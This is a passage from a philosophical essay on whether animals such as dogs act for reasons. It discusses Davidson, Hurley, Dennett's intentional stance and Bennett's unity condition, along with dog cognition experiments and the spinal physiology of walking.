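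Steward suggests that an animal is an agent when it has the power to settle what happens. A cow wandering across a field seems to have this power, because it makes movements happen that did not have to happen at just that time or in that way, even given everything that came before. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, swims in a direction that depends on a fairly small number of factors, such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If these factors fix all its movements, nothing remains for the paramecium itself to settle.

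This claim goes well beyond what the spider example supports. It requires that the cow's steps be neither determined by the past nor a matter of chance, and Steward admits that much more needs to be said about how the world could allow for that. Even if physicists discovered that every step the cow takes follows from earlier events, we would still want to distinguish a spider that walks from a spider on strings. The spider example is therefore a good reason to count the dog as an agent, whatever we think about settling.

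Steward does not conclude that dogs are rational. We might say that a blackbird ought to choose a stronger branch if its nest is to stay in the tree, but nobody can demand an excuse from the blackbird. People can train dogs, but she doubts that they can get a dog to see that one way of doing something is better than another. She also finds Boyle convincing when he says that reason transforms an animal's whole way of life. The two views are therefore partly compatible, since someone could hold that the woman and the dog both act and that reason gives the woman's actions a special form. Steward also denies that dogs are morally responsible for what they do, but she thinks this is because they lack understanding, not because they lack agency.

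### Reasons without concepts

The dog could move its own legs without having any reason to go to the bowl. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons of its own even if it lacks general concepts. A person who has the general concept "more than" can apply it to fruit, money or rainfall. Hurley raises the possibility that a monkey might work out that one monkey outranks another from what it knows about a third, but be unable to make the same inference about which tree has the most fruit. She calls such limited areas of competence "islands of practical rationality".

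She sets two conditions for acting for a reason. One is that the animal can pursue the same end by different means. Experiments on rats suggest that an animal can have this ability in some behaviours but not others. A rat keeps approaching the place where food usually arrives even when approaching prevents the food from coming, but it presses a lever less often once pressing no longer produces food. On this evidence, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson count the lever pressing as intentional action and the approaching as a conditioned response.

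A dog's walk to its bowl is also an approach to a place where food usually arrives, so it may be only a conditioned response. To find out, we would have to change what the walk achieves. For instance, we could make food appear only when the dog goes to its basket, and see whether it stops going to the bowl. Many dogs would probably stop, since owners do something similar when they teach a dog to sit and wait for its dinner.

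Hurley's other condition is that the animal can make mistakes. A thermostat turns the heating on and off to reach a target, but nothing about the thermostat itself makes it true that it has pursued one temperature badly rather than another well. Hurley thinks an animal can be mistaken because it controls its behaviour in a more complex way and because evolution has given that behaviour functions. She concedes that her case is not conclusive. But philosophers find it just as hard to say what makes it true that a person is following one rule badly rather than another well, so having concepts doesn't remove the difficulty.

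One of her illustrations comes from the psychologist Sarah Boysen, who had taught a chimpanzee called Sheba to use the numerals 1 to 4. Sheba had to point to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee. She kept pointing to the larger pile and so received the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number more often than chance. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger pile.

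Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at a pile of sweets. Hurley responds to this objection by citing a later experiment in which chimpanzees chose between sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. The sweets should have been especially hard to resist when the other dish held nothing to eat, but three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with numerals alone. This is some evidence that the symbols gave them a reason they had lacked before, though five animals are too few to settle the question.

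People also have islands of rationality. When psychologists ask them to check the rule "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other", at least nine in ten choose the wrong cards to turn over. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and they are looking for cheats. But people also have general concepts, though they don't always use them, and Hurley thinks these may depend on language. The woman can apply what she knows about queues at the bank to a queue at the pharmacy, or to one she has only read about.

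### Having a reason and reflecting on it

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock makes the bolder claim, in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), that higher animals can act intelligently, intentionally and for reasons. He takes reasons to be objective conditions, not states of mind. On this view, the dog's reason for crossing the kitchen may be that there is food in its bowl. The dog has to be able to respond to this fact, but it doesn't need to think about its own mind. Glock separates the ability to act for reasons from the ability to reflect on them.

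Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher best known for his work on the virtues, reached a similar view in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), using dolphins as his main example. He argued that some animals have reasons for acting without language, as human infants do before they learn to speak, since it would otherwise be hard to understand how infants could grow into adults who evaluate their reasons. Language, in his view, lets people stand back from a reason and ask whether it is a good one. But they remain animals, and their reasoning still depends on needs and abilities they share with other species.

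MacIntyre's argument about infants is persuasive against anyone who thinks that reasons begin only with speech, but it doesn't show exactly what the infant has before speech. Maria Alvarez shares Glock's view that reasons are facts, but doubts that animals respond to facts as reasons. She thinks a creature can do so only if it is capable of some sort of thought about what is good or what ought to be done. Glock could answer that a creature needs such thought to reflect on a reason, but not to act for one. In *Practical Animal Reasoning*, Niederl (2021) argues that, by Glock's own criteria for having a concept, animals can conceive of reasons as reasons. If that is right, the distinction between acting for reasons and grasping them as reasons no longer separates people from all other animals.

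### The dog at the foot of the oak

Davidson would reject all of these proposals, because he thinks that acting for a reason requires beliefs and that having beliefs requires language. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he retells a story by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but at the last moment it swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak, rears up and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought it natural and correct to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

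Davidson asks what the dog is supposed to believe. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden. It isn't clear whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. It also isn't clear that the dog could believe anything about trees without knowing that they grow, have leaves and can burn. No single one of these beliefs is essential, but Davidson thinks the dog can't be thinking about a tree without many beliefs like them. Steward mentions a similar worry from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who wondered whether a dog distinguishes cats from the other small animals it likes to chase.

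These questions show that our words describe the dog's mind only roughly, not that the dog has no beliefs. A small child who doesn't know that trees can burn may still believe that her ball is stuck in one. We could also say, more cautiously, that the dog takes the thing it was chasing to be up the tree.

Davidson has a further argument, which does not depend on finding the right words.

1. A creature with beliefs must be able to be surprised, by finding out that it was wrong.
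2. To be surprised, and not merely startled, it must notice a contrast between what it believed and how things turned out.
3. To notice this contrast, it needs the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
4. A creature gets this concept only by communicating in language.

Conclusion: a creature without language has no beliefs.

As Ludwig (2011) explains in *Triangulation Triangulated*, Davidson held that being able to speak a language and interpret other speakers is necessary and sufficient for having such attitudes. He supported the fourth step by comparing communication to the way surveyors locate an object by sighting it from two places. Two speakers can respond to the same cat and to each other's responses, and this gives them the idea of how things are, apart from how they seem to either speaker. Davidson admitted that he could not prove this was the only way to get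 the idea.

Adina Roskies, an American philosopher, argues in *Davidson's Master Argument* that Davidson uses "the concept of belief" in more than one sense. In a robust sense, having the concept means being able to think about beliefs as such, while in a weaker sense it only means having some grasp of objectivity. Surprise seems to require no more than the weaker sense. If the dog searches the oak, finds nothing and starts sniffing round the maple, it has corrected itself, and it is not obvious that it had to think about its own beliefs. Davidson's case that the concept of belief requires language is stronger for the robust sense, but it is doubtful that every believer needs the concept in that sense. This seems the best reply to Davidson, though it doesn't prove that the dog has beliefs, since the dog might change trees without grasping that it was wrong.

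Some experimenters have tried to test whether dogs track beliefs in the robust sense. In one study of 260 dogs, which Huber (2026) reviews in *Popperian Dogs*, someone moved food from one bucket to another, and an informant then recommended the bucket that was now empty. Most dogs ignored her, but more followed her advice if she had been away during the move, and so had a false belief, than if she had been away at another time. Huber suggests that the dogs may have treated the false belief as an honest mistake. But terriers showed the opposite pattern, and the dogs could have been reacting to when she left the room. In a later study of 240 dogs, the only clue to the informant's belief was what he could hear, and the difference between the two conditions was not significant. These results don't yet show that dogs have the concept of belief.

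Even if Davidson is right about belief, Steward can keep her view of the dog's walk. Her view requires only that the dog moves itself, and perhaps that it sees things, wants them and tries to get them.

### The dog at the crossroads

According to the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus said that the dog in effect reasons that the quarry went this way, that way or the other way, that it didn't go this way or that way, and that it therefore went the other way. He presumably said "in effect" because he did not believe that animals really have reason.

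If the dog infers by exclusion, it treats the missing scent on two roads as evidence about the third. But it may only be searching, since a dog that tries each road in turn and moves on when it finds nothing will also end up on the third. It may run without sniffing because it is excited by then, not because it has concluded anything.

Psychologists usually test for inference by exclusion with two cups. An experimenter secretly puts food under one, lifts the empty one for a moment, and lets the animal choose (*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, 2026). *What You See Is What You Get?*, a study of ravens and keas, reports that dogs at first failed a test of this kind: after watching someone lift the empty bowl, they did not go on to choose the other one. They succeeded when each hiding place had a larger outer bowl that the experimenter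 could lift without revealing the food. The experimenter lifted both outer bowls, and so no longer drew attention to only one side. This is good evidence that human cues had misled the dogs, but they may have succeeded without inference, by merely avoiding the place where they had just seen no food.

In *Aging effects on discrimination learning, logical reasoning and memory in pet dogs*, 82 dogs learned which pictures on a screen earned a reward and which did not. They then chose between a picture they knew to be unrewarded and a new one. Forty-two of the dogs chose the new picture in at least 22 of 32 trials, and almost all the others chose at random. According to the study, a dog could choose the new picture because it likes new things or avoids the old picture, so this part of the test can't show whether the dogs inferred that the new picture would be rewarded.

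A further step can separate these explanations. The experimenter shows the picture the dog has just chosen next to an even newer one. A dog that only likes new things should now choose the newer one, whereas a dog that has worked out that the first picture is correct should choose it again. Huber reports that most of the keas and cockatoos in his laboratory's tests solved a task with this step, but only three of six dogs solved a similar one. He is more impressed by Rico, a Border collie who had learned the names of more than 200 objects. When Rico's owner asked for something by a name Rico had never heard, he fetched the one object he didn't know. Liking new things could explain this choice too, unless Rico left new objects alone whenever he heard a familiar name.

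*Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports a more general objection by Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey that an animal might pass such tests by thinking that the food might be under the other cup, without concluding that it has to be there. One way to tell these apart is to use two pairs of cups, with food hidden under one cup of each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, its partner must contain food, while each cup in the other pair only might. An animal that understood this should prefer the partner. The tests with two bowls and with pictures show that some dogs can use information about where a reward is not, but they don't show that any dog reaches the conclusion Chrysippus described.

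### Copying another dog

Researchers have also tested whether dogs notice other agents' reasons. In 2007 Friederike Range, Zsófia Virányi and Ludwig Huber trained a Border collie to pull down a rod with her paw, which released food from a box. Dogs normally prefer to use their mouths for this. Some dogs watched her do it with a ball in her mouth, which gave her a good reason to use her paw, and they tended to use their mouths. Others watched her do it with her mouth free, and they tended to copy the paw action. According to a news report, *doggie see doggie sometimes do*, 21 per cent of dogs used a paw after seeing her with the ball, compared with 15 per cent of dogs that saw no demonstration. In an earlier study, one-year-old children showed a similar pattern after watching a woman turn on a lamp with her forehead while her hands were either free or holding a blanket.

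The ball itself might explain this, by distracting the dogs from the demonstrator's paw or making them more inclined to grasp things with their mouths. Range's team thought this very unlikely, but they had no condition in which a ball was present and the demonstrator's mouth was free. Kaminski, Nitzschner and colleagues (2010), in *Do dogs distinguish rational from irrational acts?*, added one. They divided 74 pet dogs into five groups, and for one group they hung the ball from the apparatus. Seeing a demonstration did not significantly affect whether the dogs first succeeded with a paw or with their mouth. But they used their mouths more when there was a ball, wherever it was.

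In a second experiment, a woman pointed to hidden food with her leg, either because she had a heavy book in her hands or for no apparent reason. The dogs found the food equally well in both cases. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that dogs are good at following patterns in behaviour but don't distinguish rational acts from irrational ones.

The replication had weaknesses, since an experimenter, not the owner, trained the dogs beforehand, and the team had to exclude 98 dogs that failed this training. But it included the control that the original experiment lacked, and the result fits the idea that the ball distracted the dogs. Huber's 2026 review still presents the 2007 result as evidence of selective imitation without discussing the failed replication, but it is safer to regard selective imitation in dogs as unconfirmed.

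This doesn't count against the view that dogs themselves act for reasons. As Hurley notes, the psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that an animal can choose flexibly between ways of achieving its own goals without being able to understand that others do the same. A dog may have a good reason for using its mouth without understanding why another dog is using a paw.

### Unwilling or unable

Dogs respond differently to people who won't give them food and people who can't. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, tested 51 pet dogs. An experimenter fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition and then stopped. In one condition she pulled the food away on purpose, in another she seemed to drop it by accident, and in a third someone had closed the gap. Each time, the food ended up on her side, and the dog could walk round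 the partition to get it. On average, 43 per cent of a dog's total waiting time before walking round, across the three conditions, came after she withheld the food on purpose, 32 per cent after she dropped it and 25 per cent when the gap was closed.

The dogs may have understood that she didn't want them to have the food, but the design does not rule out that they were responding to her tone of voice or to past experience. She said "ha-ha!" when she withheld the food, "oops!" when she dropped it and "oh!" when the gap was closed, and dogs are sensitive to tone. Many have also learned at home that they may eat what people drop and should leave what people pull away.

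Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, removed some of these cues. The experimenter wore a mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing, and the dogs could not reach the food. The 48 dogs in the first experiment still spent more time away from her, looked away more often and sat or lay down for longer when she teased them than when she dropped the food. Computer tracking of the videos confirmed that they stayed closer to her when she dropped the food.

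If the dogs had recognised that she was trying to feed them, they should have waited in the blocked condition too, but they spent even more time away from her than when she teased them. They also spent more time at the side of the enclosure, where food could have passed through a wire mesh. Völter and colleagues suggest that the dogs may have been looking for another way to get the food, though the blocked holes also reduced its smell. If they were looking for another way, their behaviour is better evidence about their own aims than about their understanding of hers. The same is true of the dogs in the earlier study that went round the partition soonest when the gap was closed.

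In a second experiment, another 48 dogs met two experimenters, one who teased them and one who was clumsy. The dogs again reacted differently to the two kinds of behaviour. But when they could then approach either woman, 47 per cent of those that made a choice went first to the clumsy one. They followed her pointing in 46 per cent of trials, and neither figure differed significantly from chance. The dogs may still have understood the women's intentions, since both women gave them the same number of treats. But Völter and colleagues accept that the dogs could have learned to tell teasing from dropping before the study, so the associative explanation remains possible.

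### Responding to a reason

A 2025 experiment by Huber's team tested dogs with nobody in sight. Beforehand, an experimenter forbade the dogs to take food from two plates. Each dog then saw and heard her chopping carrots behind a curtain. Through a gap in the curtain, it could see her from one plate but not from the other. During the test, a loudspeaker played either the chopping or street noise. Of the 36 dogs that heard the chopping, 28 went first to the plate from which they had been unable to see her, compared with 20 of the 37 that heard street noise.

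The dogs had heard the chopping only once before, so long training during the experiment doesn't easily explain their choice. They seem to have combined the sound, the ban and their memory of the room. Huber sees this as the behaviour of a "Popperian animal", Dennett's term for a creature that tries out actions in its mind before performing them. But he recognises that the dogs may either have worked out where the woman could see them or have avoided the place from which they had seen her, because people in view usually interfere. He leans towards the first explanation because other studies suggest that dogs take account of what people can see, though this experiment alone doesn't exclude the second.

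Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, explain why such alternatives are so hard to exclude. They discuss a study in which dogs learned to follow a person's pointing to find food, and then found that the person sometimes pointed to an empty container. Afterwards the dogs tended to stop following that person's pointing but still followed a new person's. Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó take this to suggest that the dogs judged the first person to be unreliable, which would mean they were evaluating their evidence and therefore responding to reasons as reasons. But the repeated disappointments could instead have weakened the dogs' association between that person's pointing and food. When an animal learns that a source is unreliable through its own disappointments, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

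Niederl and Virányi propose a test that avoids this. A dog would first learn separately that two tunnels lead to food, that one of them is opaque, and that an experimenter competes with it for food. It would then have to choose a tunnel while the competitor watches. The opaque walls are a reason to prefer that tunnel only because someone is watching. If the dog chose the opaque tunnel the first time, an association between the tunnel, the competitor and the reward couldn't explain the choice, because the dog would never have encountered the three together.

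A dog that passed would have shown that it can combine separate pieces of information and adjust its means to its end in a new situation. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that the dog had treated the opaque walls as a reason, since it may only have predicted which tunnel would let it keep the food. Glock could reply that choosing a tunnel because of such a fact is already acting for a reason, while Alvarez would still ask whether the dog thought of the fact as favouring its choice. Both could expect the same behaviour. An experimenter can also find out whether the dog in the kitchen would stop going to its bowl if the food moved, and whether it would go round a chair or try another door. If it would do these things, its walk is flexible and directed at a goal. Whether the food in the bowl is the dog's reason for walking there depends on what it takes to have a reason, which philosophers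 have to settle by argument.

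## Explaining behaviour by the pattern it fits

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could decide whether the dog goes to its bowl for a reason without first settling what concepts it has. His test is how well we can predict the dog's behaviour by treating it as an agent that wants food and believes there is some in the bowl. If this works reliably across a wide range of behaviour, then in Dennett's view the dog really does have that desire and that belief. On this view, it doesn't matter what the dog is made of, so a computer could also have beliefs and desires.

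### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She could take what he calls the physical stance and use the laws of nature to work out what the machine's circuits will do. This would work in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of work. People mostly take this stance towards computers that have stopped working, as when they say that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.

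She could instead take the design stance, ignoring the materials, assuming that every part works, and following the program's instructions one by one. Or she could take the intentional stance, treating the computer as a rational agent that knows the position on the board and wants to win, and asking which move would be best. Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was a human opponent's best hope of beating them. Dennett remarks that a player can always refuse to take it, but would then lose. The intentional stance is also the riskiest method, because it fails if the machine breaks down or if its program plays badly.

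People predict animals' behaviour in this way too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go towards the cheese. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes the method as working out what the creature ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, then what it ought to want, and finally what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. A neighbour who sees the woman leave at half past five with a prescription can predict, without knowing anything about her muscles, that she will be at the pharmacy before six.

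In 1971 Dennett said only that it is useful to ascribe beliefs and desires to a chess computer. By 1981 he claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. The later claim needs a defence, because a description can be useful without being true.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991) gives the defence in *Real Patterns*. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. A computer then misprints some of the dots at random.

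The simplest way to send someone the picture is to say whether each dot is black or white. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The sender could instead state the rule for the bars and then say which dots break it. Suppose it takes 50 bits to state the rule and the number of misprints. If there are 9 misprints, the sender and receiver can number in advance all the ways of choosing 9 dots out of 900. There are about 2⁷⁰ of these, so 70 more bits are enough to say which dots are wrong. The same calculation for other amounts of noise gives these results.

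| Misprinted dots | Bits for the rule | Bits to say which dots | Total | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1 per cent) | 50 | 70 | 120 | 780 |
| 225 (25 per cent) | 50 | 725 | 775 | 125 |
| 450 (50 per cent) | 50 | 895 | 945 | None |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The bars still meet this test when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, describing the bars and listing the errors is no shorter than listing every dot, even if the computer started from perfect bars.

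For many purposes we can leave out the exceptions. A full record of the woman's errand would give the position of each limb at each moment. "She is fetching her father's medicine" omits nearly all of this, but we can use it to predict where she will stop and what she is likely to do if the door is locked. If she lingers at a shop window, we can treat that as noise, like a misprinted dot.

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how little the materials matter. The game consists of a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Yet some small groups of cells travel across it, and in principle a builder could combine such groups into a computer that plays chess.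 One could predict what this computer will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could just look for White's best move.

The pattern need not be reproduced in the brain. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett answers with Anscombe's point that practical reasoning describes "an order which is there" in people's actions, rather than describing their mental processes.

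### Thermostats, moths, dogs and people

Critics think this view implies that believers are everywhere. Dennett points out that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, since it does exactly what such an agent would do. He excludes the lectern because describing it this way doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. But he does count the thermostat as a believer, the simplest case. It has hardly any beliefs, and they are barely about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of Canadian winters and the ability to buy fuel, its states would gradually come to be about the temperature of a room, and Dennett sees no single moment at which real belief would begin.

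The philosopher Jonathan Bennett broadly agreed with Dennett but thought the thermostat should be excluded. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain a range of behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. A mechanistic generalisation, in Bennett's sense, links a single kind of sensory input to a single kind of movement.

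In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett describes a thermostat whose switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This accounts for everything we might have explained by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 68, so Bennett regards that claim as false.

A moth circling a lamp may fail in the same way. We might say that it wants to reach the light, but one simple link between the direction of the light and its wing movements may explain all the circling. Bennett says of a similar case, a chameleon catching flies with its tongue, that a thoughtful person who learned of such a link would respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" The condition applies to ranges of behaviour, not whole creatures, so the moth could still have goals in other parts of its life. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar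 no matter how clearly something blocks the way. O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent must be able to change its behaviour when it meets an obstacle, and a creature with only one link between input and movement could hardly do that.

The dog's walk to its bowl, considered on its own, might also be a single trained link. But suppose the same dog noses open a cupboard when it smells biscuits, runs to the door when it hears shopping bags, and whines beside its owner's chair at six o'clock. These actions involve different senses and muscles, and have in common only that the dog has evidence they can get it food. If a sausage rolled under the sofa, we could predict that the dog would try to get it, without knowing whether it would dig, push or bark for help.

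Bennett adds that this unity must not be an accident. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are the only cities he knows that have a ward system of government. This fact doesn't explain why he hates any of them or help us predict whether he will hate the next one. The dog's ways of getting food, however, belong together because evolution preserved what fed its ancestors and because dogs learn what works.

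The woman's errand meets the condition even more easily. Her father's cough, an empty box or a call from the surgery might prompt her to act, and she might walk, drive, telephone or ask the neighbour. Bennett uses the same method to decide how sophisticated a thought to attribute. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want the others to climb a tree, or may want them to believe a leopard is nearby. We should attribute the second aim only if some of its calls don't fit the first. He thinks we will probably never have such evidence about a nonhuman animal. But when the woman tells her father where she is going, she wants him to know it, whatever he does with the information.

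Davidson thought that, on Bennett's view, a creature could lose its beliefs if scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that it matters whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone has found it. Dennett (1993) raises a different objection in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He says that what one theorist calls a unifying concept may strike another as inflated shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of automatic responses. The dog's search for food could be a long list of such responses.

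Bennett can accept that the dog contains a great many mechanisms, since he thinks every goal-seeking animal does. He argues that we can tell only from the goal which mechanisms belong on the list and which we might add. He also accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, so it doesn't give a sharp boundary. It still answers most of the objection that the account is too generous, because it excludes the lectern and the thermostat for a principled reason and leaves doubt only about creatures that most people are already unsure of.

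### A machine with every answer stored

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a harder case, a machine that could keep up its side of any conversation for an hour. The number of conversations that two people could type in that time is enormous but finite, so a team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Block says this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the wit in its replies came from the programmers.

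Bennett's condition doesn't seem to exclude Block's machine. No rule about the shapes of letters covers all its replies, which have in common only that they are sensible. This is no accident, because the programmers chose them for being sensible. But Bennett offers the condition as necessary, not sufficient. He also mentions the possibility that when two pieces of behaviour serve the same goal, the processes inside the creature that produce them are likely to overlap. For example, the woman's belief that the pharmacy shuts at six affects her pace, her telephone call and what she tells her father. Block's machine stores each conversation separately, so changing one would not affect the others.

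Dennett's remarks on combinatorial explosion suggest another reply. If a person had only a thousand possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences after ten turns. No brain could store that many answers, so anything that actually converses well must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage. This is a good reason to think that our friends aren't look-up tables. But Block's argument only requires his machine to be possible in principle, because Dennett's claim is about what it is to be a believer. Block's example seems to show that predictable behaviour isn't enough to make something a believer, and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters. This doesn't cast doubt on the woman's or the dog's beliefs, since neither works like the machine.

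### Does successful prediction make a description true?

A remaining objection is that the intentional stance is only an aid for limited minds. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need to mention beliefs, so perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers less intelligent than the Martians.

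When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett replies that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a fact about the world. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. By contrast, Dennett says, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers describe.

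He also argues that such patterns have causal effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what passers-by take the sign to mean than from its colour or lettering. This is a good reply to the view that intentional descriptions are mere fictions.

Dennett's claim about rival interpretations is harder to accept. He imagines Brown and Jones, who both predict Ella's behaviour very successfully but attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may treat this as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. If their overall records are equally good, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations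 to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of reporting one temperature, but switching between those scales never changes what we predict will happen next.

This also bears on Davidson's challenge. Suppose everything the woman did and would have done fitted equally well with her going out for the medicine and with her going out for the exercise. Dennett would say that neither interpretation was uniquely correct. Davidson would insist that one of the two desires might still have caused the walk. Dennett expects such ties to be very rare for creatures as complex as people, which makes his answer easier to accept.

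### One account for the dog and the woman

Anscombe and Dennett both think that an intentional description captures an order in what someone does, and that we need not look for a matching inner event. Anscombe explains this order through the question "Why?", which the woman can answer and the dog can't, while Dennett explains it through successful prediction, which is possible for both. Dennett and Davidson both think we find out what others believe by interpreting their behaviour as largely rational, but Davidson restricts belief to creatures with language.

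Dennett holds that language makes beliefs and desires more specific. Someone can order a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and it is hard to see how we could attribute that desire to a creature without words for it. People may even have to state a desire more precisely than they felt it, as when a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The woman's wish for a particular medicine from a particular shop is therefore far more detailed than anything we could attribute to the dog. Dennett still regards this as a difference of degree, but one so great that we can learn little about how a person works from knowing how a simple system works.

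O'Brien would also count both animals and people as intentional agents. She compares two cases. A cat stops stalking a pigeon when a dog appears, and a hungry child stops reaching for an apple because it belongs to her friend. O'Brien supposes that only the child treats what she notices as a reason, but she would still count the cat as an intentional agent.

Dennett also notes that beings who make predictions and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. The woman might tell her father that she will be back by half past six, and then walk faster because she said so. The dog can search for food without doing anything similar. Anscombe's followers could argue that the two differ in kind, because the woman decides what the pattern will be rather than merely fitting one. Dennett could agree that she helps to make the pattern, and still use the same method to predict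 when she and the dog will each reach the kitchen.

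## Whether a physiological explanation of walking leaves room for reasons

Unlike Nozick's Martians, we can't predict what people do from the movements of particles, but physiologists know a good deal about how legs walk. Walking is therefore a useful test of whether an account of the mechanism makes an account of the woman's reasons unnecessary, or even false.

### How the spinal cord produces steps

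In the early twentieth century the leading physiologist Charles Sherrington held that walking is a chain of reflexes, in which each movement of a leg produces sensations that set off the next. In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown, a researcher in Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool, published an experiment that showed otherwise. *Blue plaque review series* (Calabrese and Marder, 2026) describes the experiment. Graham Brown cut the sensory nerve roots of a cat's hind legs, so that no sensation from the muscles could reach the spinal cord. He disabled all the muscles except two in one leg, one that bends the ankle and one that straightens it, and attached these by threads to a recording drum. Then he cut through the spinal cord just above the part that serves the hind legs. For a while the two muscles contracted in turn, almost exactly as they do in stepping.

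The rhythm could not have come from the brain or from sensations in the legs, so the spinal cord must have produced it. Graham Brown thought that sensation only adjusts each step to the ground. He proposed that the cord contains one group of neurons for bending the leg and another for straightening it, and that each inhibits the other while it is active. When the active group tires or the silent one recovers, the silent group takes over. Researchers have since shown that two neurons can alternate in this way. They took two crab neurons that were silent on their own and used a computer to make each inhibit the other and to add a current that helps an inhibited cell recover. The neurons began to fire in alternating bursts.

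Most of Graham Brown's contemporaries ignored him, and opinion changed only after a 1961 study of locust flight reached the same conclusion. Physiologists now call such a circuit a central pattern generator, though they have not yet identified the one for walking in vertebrates. Dogs seem to have one too. *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion* cites early reports that dogs with a severed spinal cord made walking movements when someone let a bent leg drop.

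A spinal cord cut off from the brain can produce steps, but it can't direct them towards a goal such as a food bowl. The brain starts and stops the stepping and adapts it to the surroundings. According to *Involvement of the reticulospinal system in the control of locomotion* (2026), routine walking is thought to depend mainly on signals from the brainstem. The cortex can alter individual steps. *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements* (2026) reports that stimulating the motor cortex of five rats on a treadmill made them lift their feet higher and, depending on the place stimulated, move them further forwards or backwards. In people, the cortex may also send a steady signal that switches on the spinal circuits. *Exploring the cortical involvement in sensorimotor integration* (2025) suggests that this signal could represent the voluntary intent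 to walk, but offers this as only one of several possibilities.

Tazoe, Sasada and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive closed-loop spinal stimulation restores leg stepping control in humans with paraplegia*, gave ten people with spinal injuries a new way to send such commands. Six of the ten could not move their legs at all. The participants lay with their legs hanging in slings. When they gripped with one hand, a computer detected the activity of a hand muscle and triggered a magnetic coil over the lower back, and their legs began to step alternately. By changing their grip, they could start and stop the stepping and control its length and pace. They could not have walked this way, because the slings carried the weight of their legs and the legs' swing helped to keep the movement going. But the experiment shows that a person can control their stepping even when the command passes through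 a hand muscle, a computer and a magnetic coil.

### Newborns, adults and other animals

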